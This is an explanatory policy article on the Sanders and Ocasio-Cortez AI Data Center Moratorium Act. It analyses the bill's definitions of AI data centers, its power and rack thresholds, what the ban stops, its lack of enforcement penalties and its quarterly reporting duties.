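# The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act: what the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bills provide

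## What is the AI Data Center Moratorium Act?

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act is a bill in the US Congress that would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers, electricity bills and the environment. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats, sponsors the Senate version, S. 4214, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, sponsors the House version, H.R. 9442. The moratorium has no end date and would run until a later law expressly ended it.

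Both bills remain proposals. After the November 2026 elections, a group of House Democrats was still urging Congress to pass the measure, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

### Data centers, megawatts and server racks

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Email, bank records and streaming video relied on data centers long before chatbots became widely known. The computers sit in server racks, which are metal cabinets that each have a power supply and a way to remove heat.

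Companies train a large AI model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it many times over, a job they split among thousands of specialized chips. The chips constantly exchange results, so placing them close together on fast connections helps a great deal. The finished model also needs chips, because every answer it gives takes some computation. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, described data centers as the prime infrastructure for training and expanding AI.

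The usual measure of a data center's size is the power it can draw. A kilowatt is roughly what a microwave oven uses while it runs, and a megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts. Both units measure the rate of energy use, while kilowatt-hours and megawatt-hours measure the total over a month or a year, as on a household bill. Daly (2026) reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, a story for the Associated Press, that a typical AI-focused data center consumes as much electricity as 100,000 households. An American home draws a little over one kilowatt on average across the year, so Daly's figure implies an average of more than 100 MW.

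The bill's size threshold is 20 MW, but it applies to only one of the two ways a site can count as an AI data center. New York State used a 50 MW threshold when Governor Kathy Hochul paused "hyperscale" sites for a year, IET reported.

The bill has a separate figure for power per rack, 20 kilowatts, which measures how dense the computing is. At that density, a 20 MW site could power 1,000 racks if none of the power went to cooling, but some always does because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. For this reason, Hochul warned of proposals needing "massive amounts of energy and water" in her announcement, quoted in Commercial Observer's *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*.

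### Two bills, three months apart

The environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025, before there was a bill. Its policy director, Mitch Jones, later recalled in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) that people mostly dismissed the idea out of hand. Sanders endorsed it on December 16, and by Davidson's account he was probably the first member of Congress to do so.

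Sanders introduced S. 4214 on March 25, 2026, as its only sponsor, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

Ocasio-Cortez announced the legislation with him that day and introduced her own bill, H.R. 9442, on June 24, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Nine members cosponsored it at introduction: Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan, Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey, Adelita Grijalva of Arizona, Terri Sewell of Alabama, Jesús García of Illinois, Dan Goldman of New York, Steve Cohen of Tennessee and André Carson of Indiana. All nine are Democrats. Five more members had signed on by late August, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).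 The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and, presumably because of its export ban, to the Committee on Foreign Affairs.

Sanders introduced the Senate bill in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House companion thirteen weeks later, on Wednesday, June 24. Much of the press, including Daly and Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction*, reported that both lawmakers introduced the bill in March. The headline of the Guardian's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* makes the same error, but Noor's article beneath it correctly says that Ocasio-Cortez would introduce a companion bill later. A Washington Post story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer said the House bill was expected "in coming weeks." Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium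 Act* (2026) wrongly says she introduced it on a Tuesday.

### The four sections

Section 1 gives the bill its short title. Section 2 contains findings, the statement of why Congress is acting.

Section 3, the core of the bill, defines an AI data center and bans building or upgrading one from the day the bill becomes law. It also sets out what later laws must ensure before the moratorium can end (the lifting conditions). These include government approval of AI products before release, a share for workers and the public in AI's economic gains, and a group of requirements for the data centers themselves. One of the later laws must also include a provision expressly ending the moratorium (the termination clause). Finally, section 3 requires the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on AI data centers, including their water use, noise and wages, and allows the Secretary to issue subpoenas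 and conduct inspections.

Section 4 requires the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of computing hardware for AI use to countries without laws comparable to those required to lift the moratorium.

Sections 3 and 4 are the parts that would change the law, and they match in the Senate and House bills. Readers can compare the Senate bill with the House's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on Ocasio-Cortez's website, which is a draft time-stamped June 4. The findings also match, including the figures for billionaires' wealth. Both texts put Elon Musk's fortune at $826.6 billion "as of the date of introduction of this Act," although the bills were introduced three months apart.

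### What the findings contain

A bill's findings don't prohibit or require anything, but a court may consult them when an operative clause is unclear. They are useful here mainly as evidence of what the sponsors think the problem is.

The first list opens with a line about "catastrophic consequences from unchecked artificial intelligence development" and has ten entries, six of them about work. Musk predicts that AI and robots will replace all jobs. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Jim Farley of Ford expects it to eliminate half of all white-collar jobs in the country within a decade. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI expects it to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Bill Gates thinks that people "won't be needed for most things." The entry on Jeff Bezos is about Amazon's plans to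 replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots.

In one of the other four entries, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls AI ten times bigger and ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution. In another, Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, predicts constant surveillance that keeps citizens "on their best behavior." In a third, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. The last entry is about Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is building a data center in Louisiana the size of Manhattan.

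Some of the ten entries are only loosely "warnings." The entries for Bezos and Zuckerberg describe what their companies are planning or building and contain no warning from either man. Five entries also state the person's wealth, which matters to the sponsors' complaint about who is making the decisions but not to whether AI is dangerous.

Electricity appears only in the Zuckerberg entry, which puts the Louisiana site's future consumption at three times what New Orleans uses in a year. The findings focus on jobs, surveillance and human survival, and neither list mentions water, climate change or household utility bills. Those omissions are a little odd in a bill about data centers, especially since the conditions for lifting the moratorium cover electricity bills, climate and the environment.

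The second list has six entries on people who have called for regulation or a pause. The first covers Musk, who demanded regulatory oversight in 2018 and said in 2025 that he would slow AI down if he could. The next two cover Hassabis and Amodei, who conditionally support a pause or slowdown. The fourth covers Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called in 2023 for coordination among leading developers and a global regulatory framework. The fifth quotes the March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The sixth quotes a call from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it.

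Several of these findings restate the original remarks imprecisely. According to the finding on Hassabis, he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate for a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," Hassabis answered, according to the newsletter account that New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces. The condition came from Chang's question and concerned companies, and Hassabis gave a mild yes, which the sponsors made firmer. He has since moved closer to their position. In July 2026, Semafor reported, he proposed a US standards body that would examine new models 30 days before launch, with a coordinated slowdown among labs if it found major risks.

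Amodei attached a similar condition to his support. The finding quotes him as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. The March announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), dates the remark to February and includes the condition. The condition matters because the bill's construction ban would apply to sites in the United States whether or not other countries paused. The sponsors' response to other countries is the export ban, which would put pressure on them without waiting for their agreement. Neither man endorsed that arrangement in the remarks the sponsors cite.

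The finding on the open letter is more careful than Sanders's press release. It quotes in full the signatories' request that labs pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The release keeps the six months and the moratorium but omits the words about training, so a reader could easily mistake the letter for a call for something like this bill. None of the six entries calls for a halt to construction.

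### Why freeze buildings to slow AI?

The sponsors chose to target construction because they expect a shortage of new data centers to give them time. Sanders told The Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the bill aims to slow the technology so that Congress can debate guardrails. "A moratorium will give us time," he said at the March 25 press conference, where he also called AI an existential threat to the human race (VTDigger, 2026). He had made the same argument in a December post, reproduced by Futurism, about giving democracy "a chance to catch up."

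The reasoning is roughly that more capable models and more users require more computing, which requires more chips and buildings with enough power and cooling to run them. Stopping construction would therefore slow the growth of computing, and so of AI, while Congress writes the laws it has so far failed to write. The freeze would also give the industry a reason to want those laws, since it could not build without them.

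Each step is plausible, but the moratorium would slow AI only indirectly. It would not shut existing data centers or forbid anyone to train a model in one. Companies could keep using the chips they already have, and better software would get more out of them. How much AI progress would slow depends on how much it relies on new capacity, which the sponsors have not estimated. A law that limited training itself, as the 2023 letter proposed, would address the stated worry more directly. It would also be harder to enforce, because a construction site the size of Manhattan is easy to see, while a training run looks like any other computing from outside the building.

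Data centers also already face local opposition. Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with moratoriums by March. Residents there worried mostly about power bills, water and land, and a national ban on construction lets Sanders offer them the same remedy he offers people worried about unemployment or human extinction. In February, in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity but said these were "not the only reasons to support a moratorium." He also cited the loss of tens of millions of jobs and the danger that AI could escape human control.

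Ocasio-Cortez focuses more on harms that she says have already happened, namely surveillance by immigration authorities, sexual deepfakes and inflated electric bills. In March, her joint announcement with Sanders listed "the future of humanity" among the things that unsafe AI products threaten. The June announcement, the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability", although the bill she introduced that day still refers to the future of humanity.

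### The sponsors' summary and a misquoted sentence

With the March announcement, Sanders's office released the bill and a plain-language guide to it, *Section by Section*. The guide (hereafter "the sponsors' summary") has no legal force, because Congress would vote only on the bill.

The most widely quoted sentence about the legislation comes from the summary. It begins "A moratorium is hereby imposed" and ends with a demand for comprehensive AI legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people." The sentence is in neither the Senate nor the House text. But the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* introduced it with "the legislative text reads," and WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* attributed it to "the bill's text." Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI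 Data Center Construction* used the sentence's closing words to describe what the bill would require. WIBC also quoted another line from the summary, on electricity bills and climate change, as part of the legislation.

The summary is easy to mistake for the bill because it has section numbers and reads like a statute, but its wording differs in important ways. It refers to the construction or upgrading of "all new AI data center projects," which could suggest that existing sites are exempt, while the bill covers "new or existing" ones. The bill also doesn't require "comprehensive" legislation. One or more laws would be enough if they met the conditions for lifting the moratorium and included the termination clause. The Examiner and WIBC also suggested that federal rules on electricity costs would be enough to lift the moratorium, which is wrong under both the bill and the summary.

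The official titles of both bills include the words "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence," which the Times Republican quoted in November.

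## Which data centers would the bill cover?

The official titles of both bills refer to "the construction of new data centers," but the ban itself applies only to AI data centers, which section 3(a) defines. The label is a loose one, since some facilities that run no AI at all would meet the definition. A group of buildings and equipment counts as an AI data center if:

1. it stands on a single site, or on sites that are "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected";
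2. one entity, or several under common control, owns or operates it; and
3. it passes either an AI-use test or a hardware test (the names are not in the bill).

A facility passes the AI-use test if it is used "for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale." It passes the hardware test if its maximum rated power capacity or peak load is above 20 megawatts and it can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

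Because the 20 MW floor belongs to the hardware test alone, companies couldn't escape the ban just by building smaller AI sites.

A site with a capacity of exactly 20 MW doesn't meet the hardware test, because the bill requires more than 20 MW, but a rack supply of exactly 20 kilowatts is enough. The bill counts capacity as well as use, so a site built for 30 MW exceeds the threshold even if it never draws more than 12 MW. The cooling liquid has to reach "individual hardware components" or submerge the electronics. Many air-cooled data centers pump chilled water to large units that cool the air in the room, and those cooling systems wouldn't count. A cooler mounted on the back of a rack is harder to classify, since it brings water to the rack but not to any chip.

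The hardware test would make the ban easier to enforce. An inspector can read a transformer's rating or see whether liquid cooling is piped to the chips, and neither changes when a company relabels its software. But power capacity and liquid cooling are imperfect evidence that a data center is used for AI.

*Section by Section*, the sponsors' summary, is looser than the bill. It replaces the 20-kilowatt figure with the vague phrase "high-performance server racks," refers to "liquid cooling systems" without requiring that the liquid reach the hardware, and omits the ownership test. It also mentions only peak load, so the site built for 30 MW that draws 12 would escape the hardware test under the summary's wording but not under the bill's.

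### Worked cases

The bill would almost certainly cover a 5 MW site used only to run a chatbot. The site's size is irrelevant if the operator runs the model "at scale." The bill gives no figure for that term, but 5 MW of chips running all day could serve a great many people, so it's hard to see how the operator could deny operating at scale.

A 25 MW web host with air cooling and 8-kilowatt racks is probably exempt. It exceeds 20 MW, but it has neither the dense racks nor the liquid cooling that the hardware test also requires. The exemption depends more on the host's wiring than on its servers, because the bill refers to the power a site can deliver to a rack. The bill doesn't explain how to count spare capacity. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), an annual survey by a company that certifies data centers, found that 44% of operators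 mostly duplicate their power equipment in full, so that either half can carry the load. A 10-kilowatt rack may therefore have two 10-kilowatt feeds. The bill doesn't rule out adding them together to reach 20 kilowatts, though this would make little sense because one is a backup.

If the same host installed one 20-kilowatt rack, the whole site would become an AI data center, even though the rack would account for less than a tenth of one percent of the site's power. The bill requires only that the site be able to supply "a single server rack" at that level. The moratorium would then cover upgrades anywhere on the site, though it is unclear what counts as "upgrading". The host's lawyers might argue that only the dense rack is an AI data center, since only that rack has the listed feature. That argument is weak, because no rack draws 20 MW and the threshold makes sense only if everything on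 the site is added up. The argument is stronger under the AI-use test. If one building on a campus trains models and another handles email, a court could reasonably treat only the training building as used for AI.

A 30 MW cryptocurrency mine that submerges its machines in liquid would pass the hardware test without running any AI. An air-cooled mine might also pass if a shelf of mining machines counts as a "server rack." Each machine draws roughly 3 to 4 kilowatts, so about six on one shelf would reach 20 kilowatts.

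Government supercomputers would probably count too, since the bill has no exemption for public bodies, research or national defense. A supercomputer drawing more than 20 MW would almost certainly have liquid cooling. Piping liquid directly to the chips has become the industry standard for AI and high-performance computing, according to the engineering society ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles*. A smaller machine would still meet the AI-use test if scientists trained or ran models on it at scale.

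The government could reply that it isn't an "entity." Courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute leaves out the federal government, but "entity" is broader and the bill doesn't define it. Rashida Tlaib, one of the House bill's cosponsors, evidently thinks the definition can reach federal agencies. In June she proposed an amendment to another measure. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) copies the bill's definition almost word for word and would order agencies to shut down AI data centers on federal land, including military land, within 30 days and to begin removing them. Her amendment doesn't control the moratorium bill's meaning, but it would make little sense if a government-run site could never be an AI data center.

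Ownership matters most when data centers are next to each other. If one company owns two adjacent liquid-cooled halls of 18 MW each, they form a single 36 MW facility and pass the hardware test. If two unrelated companies each own and run one, the halls are separate 18 MW facilities and neither passes.

Halls owned under different names would still count together if one company operated both, or if the two owners were subsidiaries of the same parent. A landlord couldn't divide a building by tenant either, since the definition applies "regardless of whether the site is a single-occupant or multi-occupant facility." Two independent developers could build next to each other and stay below 20 MW each, but this would help them only with ordinary computing, because a hall that ran AI at scale would count on its own.

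A court would probably limit "otherwise connected" to nearby land, such as two plots that share a private road or a substation, because the phrase follows "contiguous" and "adjacent." But the phrase could be read more broadly. Companies link distant data centers by fiber-optic cable, and if a cable counted as a connection, a cloud provider's entire national network might be one facility.

### How big is 20 MW?

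Twenty megawatts is small for an AI data center. A site drawing that much around the clock would use 175,200 megawatt-hours a year (20 MW times 8,760 hours), about as much as 17,000 American homes at an average draw of 1.2 kilowatts each. That is roughly a sixth of the Associated Press figure for a typical AI-focused data center.

The number of racks that fit within 20 MW depends on how much power each one draws and how much goes to cooling and other overhead. Operators measure overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total power divided by the power its computers use. Donnellan and colleagues found an average PUE of 1.52, so a typical 20 MW site would have about 13 MW for computing.

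Rack densities vary widely. Operators in the same survey reported the most common density at their site, and their answers averaged just over 11 kilowatts, or 7.8 kilowatts without a few very dense new facilities. The most frequent answer was still 4 to 5 kilowatts, though some facilities had racks above 100 kilowatts. A presentation by the research firm IDC (2026) used the example of a medium-sized AI data center with 1,000 racks drawing 300 MW, or 300 kilowatts per rack. IDC's labeling of the figure is unclear, so it is best taken as a rough indication of where AI rack densities are heading.

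| Power per rack | Racks in 20 MW with no overhead | Racks in 20 MW at a PUE of 1.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kW (close to the most common) | 4,000 | 2,600 |
| 11 kW (survey average) | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 20 kW (the bill's threshold) | 1,000 | 660 |
| 100 kW | 200 | 130 |
| 300 kW (IDC's example) | 67 | 44 |

A conventional data center reaches 20 MW with a couple of thousand racks, while one full of current AI hardware may need only a few dozen. New buildings usually waste less power than the average, but at a PUE of 1.3, which Donnellan and colleagues describe as routine for recent construction, the rack count in the last row would rise only to 51. The 20 MW minimum therefore exempts very little AI hardware, even before the AI-use test applies.

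### How much of the industry would the hardware test catch?

The 20-kilowatt threshold is near the point where air cooling starts to become inadequate. Most respondents in Uptime Institute's *DLC adoption remains slow and steady* (2025) thought direct liquid cooling becomes necessary above 20 kilowatts a rack. But only 22% of organizations in that survey were using it, so the rack criterion probably matters more than the cooling criterion for older sites.

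A single rack is enough to meet this criterion. According to Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), 39% of facilities had at least one rack at 20 kilowatts or more, up from 32% a year earlier. Only 11% had a typical rack that dense, so basing the criterion on a site's typical rack would cover less than a third as many facilities. The true share is somewhat higher than 39% because the survey counted only racks already in place, while the bill also covers sites "designed or equipped" to power one.

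Large facilities are also becoming more common. The share with at least 30 MW of capacity for computing equipment doubled from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2026. All of those exceed the bill's 20 MW threshold. The bill doesn't exclude power for cooling, so at the average PUE, a site with a little over 13 MW of computing equipment would also reach the threshold.

The report doesn't give the number of facilities that are both large and dense. Most large sites probably have at least one dense rack, so the hardware test might cover between a fifth and a third of the facilities in the survey. This is a guess, and it may be a poor guide to the United States, since only 24% of the respondents were in the US or Canada. Just 6% were cloud and hosting companies, which build many of the biggest sites. The test would cover a much larger share of the industry if measured in megawatts rather than buildings, because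 large sites hold a disproportionate share of the computing.

It is unclear how much of that would be AI. When asked which applications were behind their densest racks, 59% of operators named ordinary business software such as databases, 21% named training generative AI, and 21% named running it (they could choose more than one). Donnellan and colleagues found that business software drives most of the increase in density below 50 kilowatts a rack, while scientific computing and AI training are the main drivers above that. A threshold of 50 kilowatts would therefore have singled out AI better than 20 does, although it would have missed some AI hardware that is a few years old.

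The gap is likely to widen. In the 2026 survey, 52% of operators had built or upgraded space for high-density equipment in the previous year, and 70% planned to do so in the next. Many companies with no particular interest in AI will replace old servers with denser ones, and a large site that does this can then count as an AI data center under the bill.

### "Artificial intelligence," "at scale" and "are used for"

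The hardware test at least has numbers in it. The AI-use test has none, and its two most important terms are undefined.

Congress defined artificial intelligence in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 as, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people set for it. The sponsors didn't adopt that definition, although they took the meaning of "export" in section 4 from an existing statute. If a court used it anyway, the AI-use test would be very broad. Spam filters, fraud detection and the software that ranks products in an online shop would all be AI, and the 25 MW web host might lose its exemption without installing any dense racks. The findings are about chatbots, robots and superintelligence, which suggests a narrower meaning, but a court would still have to decide which systems count as AI.

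"At scale" is the only limit on all this, and it could refer to the number of users, the number of chips or the size of the model. Uptime Institute (2025) found that roughly a third of operators ran some AI training or other AI work, much of it at an early stage. A survey report by 451 Research found that a "significant majority" of organizations were enabling AI workloads in their data centers. The test could cover most of the industry, down to a small server room, if any regular commercial use counted as "at scale," but only a small number of sites if the phrase meant training the most advanced models.

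The bill doesn't direct any agency to choose between these readings, so developers might have to wait for a court to decide. The export ban uses the same phrase, also without defining it. The definition of an AI data center formally applies only to section 3.

The AI-use test is also a problem because it covers buildings and equipment that "are used for" AI, in the present tense, and a data center that hasn't been built isn't used for anything yet. Read literally, the test would cover the expansion of a data center that already runs a chatbot but not the construction of a new one, which is the opposite of what most people would expect from a moratorium on new data centers.

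A court would probably treat a planned AI site as an AI data center from the start. The operative clause bans construction of "new or existing" AI data centers, and "new" would have little effect under the AI-use test if a site had to be running before it could count. But someone would then have to establish what the plan is. Developers often put up a building with power and cooling before they have signed a tenant, and the owner of a 5 MW shell could truthfully say that it didn't know what the computers would be used for.

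This argument is weaker for large projects. Power capacity and rack supply appear in the engineering drawings, and the hardware test includes the word "designed," so a half-built 100 MW hall with pipes for liquid cooling is fairly clearly covered, even though the bill requires that it "have" the capacity. The uncertainty is mostly about AI sites below 20 MW, where coverage depends entirely on the AI-use test. Adding "or intended to be used" to that test would fix the grammar, but the intended use would still have to be proved.

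### New York's thresholds

New York Governor Hochul's July 2026 order pauses state environmental permits for any data center "capable of using" 50 MW or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order is simpler than the bill because it has no separate test for AI, rack density or cooling. It also largely avoids the problem of unfinished buildings, because developers have to describe a project when they apply for a permit.

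The state legislature had set lower thresholds in A11560, a bill it passed in June. That bill treats a facility as a data center from 1 MW of peak demand and as a "large data center" from 20 MW, with some duties on renewable energy and labor starting at 5 MW, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, assembly member Anna Kelles defended the 20 MW figure against Hochul's 50 MW, arguing that facilities between the two can do significant economic and environmental harm. Her argument is about local effects and applies to any large user of power and water, so it doesn't explain the federal bill's additional criteria on racks and liquid cooling, which make sense only as an attempt to pick out AI.

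According to DLA Piper, Hochul's New York order and A11560 both exempt facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and specifically exempt Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. The federal bill has no such list of exemptions, so it would cover a university's liquid-cooled 60 MW research center that would be exempt in New York. Hochul's order would also cover a 60 MW air-cooled web host with 8-kilowatt racks, which the federal bill would allow to expand.

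## What work would have to stop, and who would enforce the ban?

Under the moratorium in the U.S. Senate text, the "construction or upgrading" of new or existing AI data centers "may not commence or proceed" from the day the bill becomes law. This covers projects already under construction as well as those that haven't broken ground, so a crew that had just poured the foundations of a 200 MW hall would have to stop. The bill has no grace period, even for putting a roof on an unfinished building to protect it from rain, though a court would probably excuse work that kept people safe.

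Existing data centers could keep running, and developers could keep planning new ones. Buying land, drawing up designs, applying for permits and ordering chips aren't construction in any ordinary sense, so a company could have its next project ready to start on the day the moratorium ended.

Whether work on power equipment would have to stop depends on who owns it. If a company installs its own gas turbines beside its data halls, the turbines are part of the AI data center and the work would have to stop. A substation that a utility owns and runs is not part of the data center, even if it serves only one customer, so the utility could finish the grid connection while construction of the data center was halted.

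The bill does not exempt repairs, projects that already have permits, or government sites, including military ones, and no official could grant a waiver. The definition probably covers federal agencies. If it does, the Pentagon would need a new act of Congress to add a hall to a military AI center.

Most state and local pauses are milder than the federal bills. Hochul's order in New York only pauses permits, so a developer that already holds them can presumably build. Oldham County, Kentucky, has an indefinite moratorium, but it covers applications to build or expand, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

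### Is a new chip an upgrade?

The bill doesn't define "upgrading." In ordinary English, upgrading something means improving it, not necessarily making it bigger. The June announcement from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez describes a narrower ban, on the "expansion of existing data centers." A court would start with the wording of the bill rather than that of the announcement.

A company that builds a second hall beside its first is clearly doing construction, and the new hall would be part of the same AI data center because the company owns both.

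A new cooling loop would usually be an upgrade too, because replacing air cooling with pipes that carry liquid to the chips lets an operator run denser hardware. Swapping a leaking pump for an identical one is a repair, which probably isn't "upgrading," so the lack of an exemption for repairs matters less than it first appears to.

Converting an ordinary data center into an AI data center is a harder case. The 25 MW air-cooled web host from the previous section isn't an AI data center until it has liquid cooling or a dense rack. Its lawyers could argue that installing the first liquid-cooling loop neither constructs a new AI data center nor upgrades an existing one, since no AI data center exists until the work is done. A court would probably reject this argument, because the finished work creates a new AI data center and because accepting the argument would let anyone convert an ordinary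 site during the moratorium.

Replacing chips is the hardest and most important case. The definition includes "equipment" and mentions server racks, and a chip several times faster than the old one plainly improves the equipment. But the definition covers "stationary items," and a technician can slide a server out of its rack in a few minutes. Section 3's heading also mentions only the construction of *new* data centers, and an operator would call the work routine maintenance. Because a heading can't override the text of its section, the argument that the bill bans faster replacement chips seems stronger, but only slightly.

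The two readings would produce very different moratoriums. If operators could install better chips, existing sites would gain computing power with each generation of hardware, up to the limits of their power supply and cooling. If they could only replace failed chips with the same model, the moratorium would go well beyond pausing construction, because manufacturers stop making old models after a few years and existing sites would slowly lose computing capacity.

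The ban could also keep finished buildings empty. Developers often complete a hall before the tenant brings in any computers. The definition counts server racks as part of the data center, so installing them is arguably the last stage of construction, which the ban would prohibit.

The word "upgrading" also covers improvements that neighbors would like, such as quieter fans, filters for backup generators and equipment that recycles water, and the bill has no exception for them. The sponsors probably didn't intend that. They could solve most of these problems by limiting "upgrading" to work that raises a site's power or computing capacity, though they would then have to decide whether faster chips count.

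### The construction pipeline

The bill would interrupt a large amount of work. North America had 66 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction in mid-2026, according to *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record* (Steele, 2026), a press release from the real estate company JLL. That is 3,300 times the bill's 20-megawatt threshold. At full load, those sites would draw about as much power as 55 million American homes.

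Customers had already committed to 95% of that capacity, and most companies signing leases were taking space due in 2028, so many of these buildings would be half finished if the bill became law in 2027. JLL also expected construction to lead to more than $700 billion of permanent debt over 30 months. Developers commonly use such debt to pay off construction loans once a building is complete, so a freeze would leave many of them owing money on buildings that earned no rent.

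CBRE (2026), another real estate company, counted only 7,481 MW under construction. That was still a record, 18% above the late 2024 peak of 6,350 MW, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*.

The two totals differ ninefold mostly because of what each one covers. CBRE counts eight primary markets. JLL found 77% of the capacity under development in newer "frontier" markets such as West Texas, Ohio and Louisiana, leaving about 15 GW in established ones. JLL also reported 28 GW that companies are building for their own use, most of which CBRE probably omits because its figures are largely about leasing.

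JLL's total is the better guide to the moratorium's reach, because the bill would apply in every state and to owner-occupied sites as well as leased ones. It is still too high, since it includes projects outside the United States and some data centers that the bill's definition would not cover.

### A ban without a penalty

The bill contains no fine or other punishment for a company that keeps building. It doesn't put any agency in charge of enforcing the moratorium, and it gives nobody a right to sue over a violation.

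The Justice Department could still ask a federal judge to order a company to stop. Courts have sometimes allowed such suits without specific permission from Congress, but a developer would contest the government's right to sue and could keep building in the meantime unless the judge issued a temporary order. Neighbors and environmental groups would have a harder time suing. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private parties can't sue to enforce a federal statute unless Congress intended to let them, and nothing in this bill suggests that intention.

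This would leave enforcement largely to the president. An administration that favored rapid AI development could decline to go to court, and it is hard to see who could force it to.

Most large companies would probably comply anyway, because banks would be reluctant to finance an illegal building and contractors might struggle to collect payment for illegal work. The weakness in enforcement matters more for companies with plenty of their own cash and a strong reason to finish first, such as several leading AI developers.

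The Secretary of Energy is the only official with explicit powers over the moratorium, and those powers are mainly investigative. The Secretary may "obtain and verify information" by issuing subpoenas, requiring written answers to questions and inspecting sites. If a company built illegally, the only possible sanction in the bill would be "conditioning future permitting on compliance with this section."

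That sanction is weak, partly because the Energy Department issues very few of the permits that data centers need. State and local agencies handle siting, construction and operation, as Troutman Pepper Locke's account of state proposals shows. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* advises developers to watch local zoning approvals, state environmental permits and requests to connect to the grid.

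If the Secretary could put conditions only on the department's own permits, such as those for power lines that cross a national border, the conditions would affect hardly any data centers. Controlling state and local permits would raise a constitutional problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress can't order state officers to carry out a federal program. Other federal agencies issue some relevant permits, such as permits to build in wetlands, but the bill doesn't tell them to follow the Secretary's instructions.

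The clause's placement weakens it further. It appears in a list of ways to obtain information, so a developer could argue that the Secretary may hold up a permit only until the company answers questions.

Other data center bills in Congress have much tougher enforcement clauses. The PRICE Act, which sets clean-power requirements, includes a civil penalty of up to $100,000 a day and would give the Secretary of Energy 30 days to set up a process for imposing it, according to the bill's text. The GRID Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to a summary by CongressDocket. Adding a similar penalty to the moratorium bill would take a few lines.

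### The quarterly reports

The Secretary of Energy would also have to send Congress a report on AI data centers every three months and post it on the department's website. For each AI data center, the report would have to include at least:

1. the financial vehicles involved in its operation;
2. its water use;
3. its energy use and infrastructure needs;
4. its greenhouse gas emissions, on and off the site, with the results of air quality monitoring at the fence;
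5. its wastewater and heat output;
6. the chemicals it uses for cooling;
7. its noise levels;
8. its workers' wages and benefits;
9. the number of temporary and permanent jobs it has created;
10. its agreements on land, utilities or government bodies; and
11. a certification that it has used no federal, state or local subsidies.

The list would make public much of what companies now keep private. "Financial vehicles" presumably means the separate companies through which developers own and borrow against their sites, and the tenth item would cover agreements with local officials. The bill has no exception for trade secrets or classified work, so, read literally, it would require an intelligence agency's electricity use to be posted on a public website.

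All of these duties fall on the Secretary. The moratorium bill has no clause directly ordering operators to file anything, whereas the reporting clause in S. 4213, another Senate bill, applies to "each data center operator." The department would have to work out which sites count, ask their owners for data and subpoena those that refused.

A subpoena can obtain existing documents, but many operators may never have measured the noise at their fence. The fourth item also covers records that may not exist, since the bill would require the results of fenceline monitoring without requiring anyone to install monitors. These monitors generally track pollutants that affect people nearby, such as soot and nitrogen oxides, and are of little use for greenhouse gases.

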